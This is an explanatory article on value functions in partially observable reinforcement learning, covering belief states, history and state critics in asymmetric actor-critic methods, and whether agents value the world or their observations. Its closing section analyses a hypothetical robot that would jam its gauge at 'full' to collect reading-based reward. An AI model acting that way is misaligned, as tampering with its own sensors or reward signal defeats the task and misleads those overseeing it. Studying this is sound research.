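# Value functions over observation histories in partially observable reinforcement learning

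## What can an agent know when it cannot see the whole state of the world?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, learns from a numerical signal called the reward, without being shown the right actions. The agent tries actions, and a learning algorithm makes those that led to more reward more likely. Many of these algorithms rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation onwards.

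The simplest theory assumes that the agent sees its whole situation, as a chess program sees the board. Most agents in the physical world see only part of theirs. A robot's camera, for example, shows what is in front of it but not what is behind the next door. Such an agent has to estimate value from its past observations and actions, which makes it unclear whether the values it learns are about the world behind the observations or only about the observations.

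### Reward, return and value

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment produces a reward $r_t$. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. The thing to maximise is the return, a sum of all rewards from now on in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite (a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$). We can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the run continues for another step.

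Value is expected return, the average of $G_t$ over everything that might happen if the agent follows a given policy from its present situation. When the first action is fixed in advance, this quantity is called the Q-function. Since $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the value now should equal the expected reward on this step plus the expected discounted value of the next situation. Temporal-difference learning algorithms use this relation to update their estimates. After each step, they move the current estimate $V$ a little towards $r + \gamma V'$, where $V'$ is the estimate for the next situation. They need no knowledge of how the environment works.

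The standard model for the fully visible case is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that sees the state does not need to remember the past.

### The tank and the gauge

Suppose a robot keeps a water tank filled. It gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the tank is full, and 0 otherwise. It can run a pump or wait. It can't see inside the tank, only a gauge that reads "full" or "empty" and is right 90% of the time, whether the tank is full or empty. The tank's true condition is the latent state, and the gauge reading is the observation.

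The algorithm that trains the robot receives the reward, but the robot does not get it as an input. If the robot did, the reward would reveal the tank's condition at every step, and the gauge would be redundant.

This set-up is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by adding to an ordinary Markov decision process a set of possible observations and a function $O(o \mid s', a)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to latent state $s'$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ still describes how the latent state changes, and the reward function $R(s, a)$ still depends on the latent state and action, not on the observation. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) gives the example of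 a frog jumping between lily pads in fog, unsure which pad it is on but able to gather some information before each jump.

A robot that reacts only to its latest observation is prone to aliasing, which means treating two situations as the same although they call for different predictions or actions. In Murphy's example, an image of a door might come from many places in a building, each with its own right move. Baisero's *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)* gives a harsher case, a maze in which the agent sees only the three-by-three patch of cells around it. A fixed rule that maps patches to moves can reach the goal when the agent arrives from one side but fail when it arrives from the other. Adding random moves gets the agent there eventually from both sides, though slowly, while a fixed rule with memory gets it there every time.

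So the agent needs its history, the whole sequence of past observations and actions:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The history includes the agent's own actions because they change the part of the world that the agent cannot see. In an example from Baisero's lecture, a baby may or may not be hungry, and its crying is an unreliable sign of hunger. Starting from even odds, one cry raises the probability of hunger above 0.9. The same cry a few steps after a feed is much weaker evidence. A record of cries alone would not distinguish the two cases, and the robot would have the same problem if it recorded its gauge readings but not its pumping.

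### From history to belief

The history contains everything the agent has to go on, but in raw form it does not answer the question of whether the tank is full. The belief state does. It gives the probability of each latent state given the history, $b(s) = \Pr(s \mid h)$. ("Belief" is a technical term here, and carries no claim about psychology.)

An agent with a belief state can update it one step at a time, without going back over the whole history. When it takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new belief in each latent state $s'$ is

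$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

This update follows Bayes' rule. The sum on the right uses the old belief and the known effects of the action to predict the probability of $s'$ before the new observation arrives. The factor $O$ then corrects that prediction, raising the probability of states under which the observation was likely and lowering the probability of the rest. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

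In the tank example, the agent starts from even odds, and the tank's state stays fixed while the readings come in, so the prediction step changes nothing. A reading of "full" has probability 0.9 if the tank is full and 0.1 if it is empty. After one "full" reading, the agent's belief that the tank is full is $0.9 \times 0.5$ divided by $(0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5)$, or 0.90. Working in odds is quicker, because each "full" reading multiplies the odds that the tank is full by nine and each "empty" reading divides them by nine.

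| Readings so far | Odds, full to empty | Belief that the tank is full |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| full | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| full, full | 81 : 1 | about 0.99 |
| full, empty | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| full, full, empty | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |

If the tank's state doesn't change, a robot that has seen "full, empty" has the same belief about the tank as it did at the start, and "full, full, empty" leads to the same belief as a single "full". The belief depends only on how many more "full" readings than "empty" ones the robot has seen, so one whole number can summarize a thousand readings.

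Counting the readings is enough only if the tank doesn't change between them. Suppose a full tank has a 20% chance of running empty between readings, and the robot never pumps. Then "full, empty" gives a belief of 0.22 that the tank is full, while "empty, full" gives 0.44. The order matters because the older reading is weaker evidence about the tank's current state. The update formula accounts for this without any change, but a simple count of readings does not.

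An agent can also learn from what it fails to observe. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which the third is a goal that the agent would recognise, while the other three look identical. Moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise go the opposite way. The agent starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells, tries to go east twice, and sees no goal either time. Its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 0.33 to 0.74, because it would probably have reached the goal if it had started further west.

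### Why the belief is enough

The belief omits most of the history, including the order and timing of past events, except where these bear on the current latent state. Yet an agent that keeps only its belief can act as well as one that keeps the whole history. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic for optimal action, meaning that it summarizes the history without losing anything needed for the task.

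The argument is short. Take any plan $p$ for the future, including one that reacts to readings yet to come. Because the process is Markov, whatever happens from now on depends on the past only through the present latent state. Let $\alpha_p(s)$ be the return the plan would earn on average if the latent state were $s$. Then the plan's expected return after history $h$ is

$$\sum_s b(s)\, \alpha_p(s)$$

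and the history appears in this expression only through $b$. Two histories with the same belief therefore give every plan the same expected return, so the best plan for one is also a best plan for the other.

The result goes back to the 1960s. Monahan credits Striebel with the proof for a wide class of control problems, and names Aoki and Åström (*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, 1965) among those who formulated such problems at about the same time. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) then showed that, with a finite number of decisions left, the optimal value as a function of the belief is made of straight pieces that join into a convex surface, which bends upwards towards the edges.

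The tank example shows where that shape comes from. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the robot has one decision left and that pumping reduces the reward by 0.05 but always leaves the tank full. Waiting then gives an expected reward of $b$, where $b$ is the belief that the tank is full, and pumping gives 0.95 whatever the belief. The best value is the larger of the two, so it stays at 0.95 until $b$ reaches 0.95 and then rises in a straight line. The robot should therefore pump after one "full" reading ($b = 0.90$) and wait after two ($b \approx 0.99$).

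The most likely state is "full" in both cases, so a robot that remembered only its best guess could not tell them apart and would get one wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues argue more generally that an agent needs to account for how uncertain it is. A lost robot, for example, may do well to stop and read a map.

The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of information. Suppose the robot has a belief of 0.90 and takes one more reading before it decides. With probability 0.82 the gauge reads "full", the belief rises to about 0.99, and the robot waits, for an expected reward of about 0.99. With probability 0.18 it reads "empty", the belief falls to 0.50, and the robot pumps, for a reward of 0.95. The average is 0.981, compared with 0.95 without the extra reading, so the reading adds about 0.03 to the expected reward. A POMDP needs no separate mechanism to encourage information gathering.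 Kaelbling and colleagues stress that it does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both.

An agent can act well without being certain of the state. In Baisero's example, the parent receives a penalty of 5 for each feed and 10 for each step on which the baby is hungry. The parent will rarely be sure that the baby is hungry, so good behaviour means feeding it when hunger seems likely enough.

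Replacing the state with the belief turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, with beliefs as its states. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) still uses this formulation. The reward in this new process is the original reward averaged over the belief, $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$. If a robot waits when its belief is 0.90, its reward in this process is 0.90.

Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent whose reward is computed from its belief appears to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities match how often each state really occurs, and the average reward under the belief is the true expected reward. The reply is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. Suppose the robot models its gauge as 99% accurate when it is really 90% accurate. After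 one "full" reading, it believes with probability 0.99 that the tank is full, but the tank is full in only 90% of such cases, so the robot expects more reward than it will get on average.

### Why learning agents seldom compute it

The belief update contains $T$ and $O$, so to use it the robot must already know how the tank behaves and how reliable the gauge is. Monahan states that the theory takes every element of the decision process as known except the current state, which makes it a theory of planning. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) contrast planning, which computes the best policy from complete knowledge, with reinforcement learning, which has to find a good policy by interaction.

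The robot can learn the model from experience to some extent, but the gauge readings alone may not be enough. If the tank stays either full or empty throughout each run, and is full in half of the runs, a gauge that is right 90% of the time produces equal numbers of runs with mostly "full" readings and runs with mostly "empty" ones. A gauge that is wrong 90% of the time produces the same pattern, so no number of readings would show which gauge the robot has. The reward would show this because it depends on the tank's actual state.

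Even with the right model, an exact belief is hard to compute. A world with thirty on-or-off features has more than a billion latent states, and an exact belief needs a probability for each. Finding the best policy is harder still, and Abel and Herrmann cite two classic results that show this. Planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves it in a reasonable amount of time. With no limit on the number of steps, planning is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) explains that, for these reasons, practical algorithms learn values directly from histories, and values written in terms of beliefs are mostly of theoretical interest.

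With two actions and two readings, the robot faces about a trillion possible continuations over twenty steps, so it will almost never meet the same long history twice and has to compress what it has seen. The crudest method keeps only the last few observations. For the tank, a window of one reading treats "full, full" and "empty, full" as the same, although the belief that the tank is full is 0.99 after the first and 0.50 after the second. Murphy also describes predictive state representations, which drop the latent state and summarise the history by the probabilities of future observations, so an agent can predict well without a variable for the tank.

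More often, engineers hand the job to a neural network that reads sequences, and let training decide what to keep.

A recurrent network reads the sequence while carrying a list of numbers, its memory vector, from each step to the next. At step $t$ it computes a new memory vector $m_t = u(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ from the old one, the last action and the new observation, and a second function turns $m_t$ into an output such as a value estimate. Training adjusts both functions by tracing errors in the output back through the earlier steps. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that this update has the same form as the belief update, which also takes an old summary, an action and an observation and returns a new summary. For the fixed tank, a single number would be enough memory if it rose by one for each "full", fell by one for each "empty", and was converted into a probability at the end. But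 nothing in the architecture makes the memory vector a belief, and Murphy cautions that recurrent policies typically do not plan to gather information, because they do not represent uncertainty explicitly.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, keeps old observations available, up to a maximum length, instead of compressing them into one running summary. The network therefore need not select in advance what to remember. It turns each item in the sequence into a vector and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant each earlier item is to the current one and mixes in information from the earlier items in proportion. For the fixed tank, the network could attend equally to all past readings to get the share that were "full", then combine that share with the number of readings to recover the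 count. Transformers need more computation as the history grows, and they need a lot of data. Baisero notes that they owe much of their success in language to enormous datasets, which are seldom available in reinforcement learning.

Either network, trained well on the tank, will output high values after a run of "full" readings and low values after a run of "empty" ones. During training, the reward came from the tank, the inputs came from the gauge, and the learning algorithm checked only whether the outputs predicted the reward. A network might use the readings as evidence about the water and attach value to the water, or it might attach value to the readings themselves. Networks of both kinds could output identical numbers on every history that training produced, so those outputs might not show whether an agent has learned to value the tank or the gauge.

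## Why is value defined on histories, and what goes wrong when it is defined on states?

In the tank example, reward depends on the water, but the robot can estimate future reward only from gauge readings and its own past actions. Reward is therefore a function $R(s,a)$ of the latent state and the action, while the agent's value is a function $V(h)$ of its history. The two are easy to confuse because both take the state as input in a fully observable environment.

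Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, connect them through the history reward

$$R(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a) \mid h],$$

which averages the reward for action $a$ over the latent states that the history leaves open. The value of a policy $\pi$ then satisfies a pair of Bellman equations, which express value now in terms of value one step later:

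$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^\pi(h,a), \qquad Q^\pi(h,a) = R(h,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[V^\pi(hao)\right]$$

Here $hao$ is the history $h$ extended by the action $a$ and the next observation $o$. $V^\pi$ averages over the actions the policy might take, and $Q^\pi$ adds the expected reward for this step to the discounted value of the longer history.

The latent state no longer appears explicitly, although $R(h,a)$ and the probabilities of $o$ both average over it. $V(h)$ can therefore be read in two ways that give the same numbers. It is the expected reward from the tank given the evidence, and it is also the value of $h$ in a process with no tank, whose states are histories.

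### Value as a function of belief

For the best possible policy, the history matters only through the belief state $b$. With $t$ steps left, the optimal value is

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}(b')\Big]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$, and $V_0 = 0$.

Like the tank's value with one decision left, this function is piecewise linear and convex. Kaelbling and colleagues explain why with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan for $t$ steps, with an action at the root, a branch for each possible observation, another action at the end of each branch, and so on. Like any fixed plan's value, a tree's value is the average of its values in each state, weighted by $b(s)$, so plotted against the belief it is a straight line (or a flat plane, if there are more than two states). The agent picks the best tree for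 its belief, so $V_t$ is the upper surface of a finite set of these lines.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and a sign tells which. The agent stands at the doors with belief $b$ that the prize is on the left. Going to read the sign and coming back takes two steps, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Three plans matter:

| Plan | Return if prize is left | Return if prize is right | Value at belief $b$ |
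|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 | $b$ |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1 | $1-b$ |
| Read the sign, then open the door it names | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The best value is flat at 0.98 for beliefs between 0.02 and 0.98, and rises to 1 at either end. Without the sign, it would be V-shaped, with a minimum of 0.5 at even odds. Kaelbling and colleagues give the intuition that the agent gets less reward in the middle of the range because it is too uncertain there to choose well.

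The number of trees grows very fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 trees for two steps, 128 for three, and about 9 × 10^307 for ten. Most of them are not the best choice at any belief, so planning algorithms can discard them.

### Two histories, one state

An agent with an imperfect policy might sometimes read the sign on its way to the doors and open the right one, and at other times go straight to the doors and pick at random. At the doors, its value is 1 if it has read the sign and 0.5 if it hasn't.

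The latent state consists of the agent's position and the location of the prize. It does not include whether the agent has read the sign, because reading the sign changes the agent's memory and nothing else. Both histories therefore end in the same state. If 80% of visits to the doors follow a reading, a value function that takes only the state as input averages to

$$V(s) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9,$$

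which is too low for one history and too high for the other.

The agent can't use $V(s)$ when it acts, because it can't see $s$. Engineers want $V(s)$ for training, which often takes place in a simulator that stores the true state. An actor-critic method trains two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value. The critic is used only to train the actor, so it can receive information that the actor never gets. Methods that exploit this are called asymmetric. Baisero and Amato analyse a common version in which the critic receives only the state. It is based on a 2017 method by Pinto and colleagues for training robots from images. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), two methods for training teams of agents, MADDPG and COMA, popularised such critics on the intuition that the true state would help with partial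 observability.

The critic's job is to supply the values in the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi$ points towards parameters that make $a_t$ more likely after $h_t$, and $Q^\pi$ scales the step. The formula requires history values. In practice, many algorithms replace $Q^\pi$ with the temporal-difference error $r + \gamma V' - V$, computed from the critic.

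Suppose again that the detour to the sign adds two steps. With correct history values, the detour is worth $0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$, against 0.5 for going straight to the doors. A critic that receives only the state assigns 0.9 to arriving at the doors by either route. The detour then appears to be worth $0.98 \times 0.9 = 0.88$, against 0.90 for going straight, so training pushes the policy away from the sign. As the agent reads the sign less often, $V(s)$ falls towards 0.5, but the comparison never reverses, because both routes lead to the same value and the detour reaches it two steps later. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the problem in the same way, noting that there is no point in collecting information about a state that is already known.

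### Ill-defined and biased

Baisero and Amato prove two separate results about $V(s)$. The more surprising is that, for a policy with memory, $V(s)$ generally has no definite meaning. To compute it, one needs the probability of each action in state $s$. The policy chooses actions from histories, so this probability is

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid h),$$

where the sum covers histories of every length. But a POMDP defines the probability of a history only at a particular step. An agent at the doors on step 3 may have had no time to read the sign, while one that arrives on step 5 may well have read it. The question "how likely is it that an agent at the doors has read the sign?" has no answer until someone decides how to weight the different steps. The 80% above assumed such a decision. In training, whatever data came in most recently makes the decision by default, and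 Baisero and Amato expect the critic's target to keep shifting as a result.

Better definitions can fix this part of the problem. *On Centralized Critics* weights each history by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted, which gives a unique $V(s)$. Baisero and Amato consider a separate function $V_t(s)$ for each step, which is also well defined but harder to learn.

They also prove that even a well-defined $V(s)$ is generally a biased estimate of $V(h)$. It is unbiased only if $V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}[V(s)]$ for every history. The proof takes two histories that lead to the same belief but to different behaviour. In one of their tasks, for example, an agent that turns left four times has the same information as one that turns right four times, yet a policy may act differently afterwards. The two histories can then have different values. When they do, the equation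 fails for at least one of them, because the average of $V(s)$ under their shared belief is the same for both.

That proof uses a policy that acts differently on the same evidence, which a good agent has no reason to do, but the bias also affects more sensible policies. In the two-door example, the agent's behaviour depends only on its belief, and $V(s)$ still averages to 0.9 after both histories. The example also shows that $V_t(s)$ can be biased, a question Baisero and Amato leave open. If the agent that skips the sign waits for two steps, both histories reach the doors at the same time, and $V_t(s)$ mixes them just as $V(s)$ does.

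Agents without memory have the problem too. In another example from the paper, a hidden state is either good or bad and never changes. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad one produces "good" or "bad" with equal probability. The agent copies its latest observation and earns a reward of 1 whenever it outputs "good". Starting from even odds, a single "good" observation raises the belief in the good state to 2/3. The average of $V(s)$ under that belief is $\frac{5}{6(1-\gamma)}$, but the true history value is $\frac{6-\gamma}{6(1-\gamma)}$. The gap is 1/6 for any $\gamma$. It arises because $V(s)$ in the bad state includes the chance of a "bad" observation on this step, although the agent has already seen a "good" one.

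State values are safe when the observation reveals the whole state and the policy depends only on that observation. Baisero and Amato point out that this was nearly true of the tasks Pinto and colleagues used to test their method, where each image showed the whole workspace. So the success of state critics on those tasks is weak evidence that they work when information is hidden.

### Giving the critic both

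The repair is to give the critic the history as well as the state. The history-state value $V^\pi(h,s)$ is the expected return when the agent has history $h$ and the latent state is $s$:

$$V^\pi(h,s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^\pi(h,s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi(h,s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value at the next history and state.

The history determines what the agent will do and the state determines how the environment will respond, so together they fix the expected return. Averaging over the belief recovers the history value:

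$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[V^\pi(h,s)\right]$$

Suppose the agent always opens the left door when it hasn't read the sign. Then $V(h,s)$ is 1 if the prize is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, and the average is the correct 0.5. If the agent has read the sign, $V(h,s)$ is 1 in both cases. $Q$ averages in the same way, and the factor $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$ does not depend on the state, so replacing $Q(h,a)$ with $Q(h,s,a)$ leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

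Baisero and Amato tested this on eight navigation tasks. They searched over 45 settings per task, then did 20 runs for each method. They compared three critics in the same algorithm and also ran two versions whose networks received only the last two or four actions and observations. These short-memory versions did poorly on most tasks, which confirms that the tasks need memory.

| Task | History critic | State critic | History-state critic |
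|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell, two sizes: ask a priest which exit is good | fails | fails | learns |
| Shopping, two sizes: query an item's position, then buy it | learns | slow, ends up worse | best of the three |
| Car-Flag: find out which end of a line is good | fails | learns | learns |
| Cleaner: cover a maze with two robots | learns | learns, then collapses | learns |
| Memory-Four-Rooms, two sizes: match an exit to a beacon's colour | learns | fails | learns |

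Heaven-Hell is nearly the same as the two-doors problem. One exit gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the larger version has only 36 latent states. At the fork between the exits, the state critic's output was the same whether or not the agent had visited the priest, because the latent state does not record the visit. The history-state critic gave higher values after a visit, which reinforces visiting the priest.

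Bias can't fully explain the state critic's failure on Heaven-Hell, though, since the unbiased history critic failed there too. Baisero and Amato attribute the history critic's failure to the difficulty of learning a useful summary of the history from reward alone. Car-Flag also requires the agent to find information before it chooses an end, yet the state critic did well there. Perhaps a car moving back and forth on a line comes across the information without much incentive to look for it.

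### What the critic gains from the state

If $V(h)$ is already the right quantity for the policy gradient, it is not obvious why adding the state to the critic's input should help. Baisero and Amato argue that, in theory, any state drawn at random from the belief would work just as well as the true one. They conjecture that the state acts as a hint about the belief, which the critic would otherwise have to infer from the history.

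Their argument assumes a critic with the complete history, but real networks keep a lossy summary. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, study an agent with a fixed rule for updating its memory. They derive upper bounds on the critic's error after a finite amount of training. Without the state, the bound contains an extra term for aliasing. For a critic that updates from one step to the next, this term is $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ times an average over starting points of

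$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, \lVert \hat b_k - b_k \rVert\Big]$$

where $b_k$ is the belief given the full history, $\hat b_k$ is the belief given only the agent's memory, and the bars measure the distance between them. For the tank robot that remembers only its last reading, $\hat b$ is 0.90 after any "full", which is 0.09 away from the true belief after "full, full" and 0.40 away after "empty, full". When the critic receives the state as well as the memory, the whole term disappears.

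This supports using the state where memory is poor, but the theorem compares bounds, not actual errors. It also covers only critics that are linear in their input features. The authors note that the error term from estimating the gradient may be larger when the critic receives the state.

The critic doesn't need the full state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving the critic any signal $i$ that depends on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}[V(h,i)]$. Across 12 tasks with 20 runs each, a well-chosen partial signal often matched or beat the full state. In a separate synthetic task, the agent observed two of the state's five features, but almost all the reward depended on two others. Adding those two to the critic's input gave a total score of about 123,000 over training, compared with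 119,000 for the full state and 106,000 for the history alone. The standard deviations were 16,000 to 18,000, so the small lead over the full state may be noise.

In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) give the critic the state $s$ and the policy's own memory vector $m$ instead of the history $h$. They prove that $V(m,s) = V(h,s)$ for every situation the policy can reach. The two values are equal because the policy's future actions depend on the past only through $m$, and the environment depends on it only through $s$. If the memory vector has lost the message on the sign, the policy will guess, and 0.5 is the correct value. The state is needed because two histories can produce the same memory vector in different states.

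In one experiment, a simulated drone learned to catch another using a camera, with 20 training runs per critic. The new critic learned faster than one with its own separate memory and ended up performing at least as well. It did slightly better than a critic given only the state when a wall could hide the target, but no better in an open arena. The bias of a state critic may therefore do little harm when the state already reveals most of what matters about the history.

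Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, applied the same idea to language models, training 4-billion-parameter models on reasoning tasks. In one task, the model filled in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time, while the critic also received the solved grid. Critics with extra information gave the best results in all four comparisons, with the largest gain on Sudoku.

Their method also shows when a critic's bias matters. It subtracts the critic's estimate from the return the model actually earned, and never uses the estimate in place of future reward. Any estimate then adds no bias, provided that its extra input does not depend on the action the policy is about to take. Even $V(s)$ adds no bias when used this way. The problem at the two doors arises because $V(s)$ replaces the reward still to come.

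### What reaches the policy

A critic trained on the true state can thus shape a policy that never receives that state. Imitation works differently, because an expert that is given the prize's location would never read the sign. A policy trained to copy that expert would walk straight to the doors and have to guess. A history-state critic gives the policy credit for reading the sign because it estimates the return this policy will get with its limited information.

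With exact values, Ebi and colleagues' result means that a policy receives the same updates on average whether its critic receives the state or only the history. The critic's access to the world is therefore not a reason to think that the policy learned to value the world. *Echo* (2026), which trains agents that act from images, similarly explains that averaging the critic's gradients over the states paired with each observation gives the gradient of a value defined on observations.

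If the sign is always right during training, an agent that has read it is certain where the prize is, and $V(h,s)$ equals $V(h)$. "Open the door with the prize" and "open the door the sign indicates" then describe the same actions, and both critics reinforce them equally. With imperfect critics and limited training, the choice of critic can determine whether the agent learns to read the sign at all, as Heaven-Hell showed, but not which of the two descriptions fits the resulting policy.

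The history-state critic's values depend on the latent state, which it takes as input. But engineers discard the critic after training, and the actor that remains outputs only action probabilities. In Louette and colleagues' design, the critic's prediction errors never adjust the policy's memory. If the deployed policy has values of its own, researchers have to find them in its internal activity or its choices.

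## What would it mean for an agent to value the world rather than its observations?

Saying that the tank robot values the water could mean three things. Its memory might encode how likely the tank is to be full. The robot might compute its values from that information. Or its values might be about the tank itself, with the gauge readings serving only as evidence.

A robot can encode the information without using it. If it stores every reading, a researcher could train a probe, a small model that extracts a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the exact belief that the tank is full. The robot's value estimate might still depend only on the latest reading.

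A robot can also compute its values from its belief about the tank without valuing the tank itself. If it values "full" readings, it has to predict them, and the best guide to the next reading is how likely the tank is to be full. Such a robot has a value over observation patterns, which depends only on what it observes, whereas a value over latent features depends on the actual state of the world.

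### Testing whether values depend on the belief

Suppose the tank's condition stays fixed while the readings come in, and the run has no set end, so a longer history doesn't mean less time left. The histories "full" and "full, empty, full" then both give a belief of 0.90. A robot that computes values from its belief must value the two histories equally, while one that uses a rougher summary may value them differently.

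| Readings | Belief that the tank is full | Share "full" | Number "full" | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 | full |
| full, empty, full | 0.90 | 0.67 | 2 | full |
| full, full, empty | 0.90 | 0.67 | 2 | empty |
| full, full | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2 | full |

A robot that uses the share or the number of "full" readings would value "full" and "full, empty, full" differently. A robot that uses only the latest reading would value them the same, so detecting this robot requires the history "full, full, empty". Comparing "full" with "full, full" also helps, because the belief rises but the share does not.

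A robot that fails the test may still be tracking the tank. If it is unsure whether the gauge works, then "full, empty, full" is evidence that the gauge is faulty. Suppose the robot thinks the gauge is equally likely to be working, and right 90% of the time, or broken, and reading at random. It then assigns a probability of 0.70 to the tank being full after "full" and 0.61 after "full, empty, full", so it should value the two histories differently. A robot with an imperfect policy can also fail the test if, as in Baisero and Amato's proof, the policy behaves differently after two histories that lead to the same belief.

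A robot that passes the test may be using a shortcut that works only for this tank. Subtracting the number of "empty" readings from the number of "full" ones gives the right ranking for every row of the table, but it fails when a full tank can run dry between readings, because the order of the readings then matters.

### Rewarding the water or the reading

Even a perfect score on such tests shows only that the values depend on the belief. Consider two robots that both compute it exactly. One gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the tank is full, and the other gets 1 for each step on which the gauge reads "full". If $b$ is the probability that the tank is full, the expected reward for the reading is

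$$0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.8\,b$$

Over a whole run, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is therefore

$$J_{\text{reading}}(\pi) = 0.1 \sum_t \gamma^t + 0.8\, J_{\text{tank}}(\pi)$$

If no action affects the gauge or the length of the run, the first term is the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. In an endless run with $\gamma = 0.99$, a history worth $V$ to the first robot is worth $10 + 0.8V$ to the second, so both robots assign the same value to histories that produce the same belief.

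The condition about length matters. Suppose the tank has a hole that the robot can't repair, and the robot can switch itself off. The tank reward is 0 whether or not it does. The reading reward averages 0.1 per step while the robot stays on, because the gauge is sometimes wrong.

Other costs matter too, though the difference may never affect what the robot does. In the earlier example with one decision left and a pumping cost of 0.05, the reading reward lowers the belief above which the robot should wait from 0.95 to 0.9375. But no sequence of readings of a fixed tank produces a belief between those two thresholds.

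The robots now have a lever that jams the gauge at "full". Each assigns a probability of 0.2 to the tank being full, and a refill leaves the tank full 95% of the time.

| Action | Expected tank reward | Expected reading reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Refill the tank | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Jam the gauge | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Although the two robots have the same information and the same belief, the one whose reward depends on the tank should refill it, while the one whose reward depends on the reading should jam the sensor.

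The choice reveals what a robot values only if the robot understands the lever. A robot that values the water might pull the lever because it mistakenly believes this fills the tank, and one that values readings might refill the tank because it doesn't know that the gauge can jam. Experiments in which a sensor's reading doesn't match the world have to rule out both mistakes.

### What training data can identify

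Engineers can know which reward they used in training without knowing which reward the robot's values will match when something changes. Suppose they used the tank reward, and the alternative is a rescaled reading reward that gives 1.125 for "full" and −0.125 for "empty". The rescaled reward averages $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$ when the tank is full and 0 when it is empty. The two rewards differ on single steps, but values are averages, so every policy has the same values under both. A network that has learned to predict one return has therefore learned to predict the other. With the lever working, though, jamming is worth 1.125 under the rescaled reward and refilling only 0.95.

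In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse this kind of ambiguity in general, asking how much unlimited data could reveal about a reward function in a fully observable Markov decision process. The tank fits their setting if the state includes both the water and the gauge reading. The rescaling is an example of what they call $S'$-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. They prove that a Q-function determines the reward only up to such changes, so nothing computed from a Q-function can determine it more precisely.

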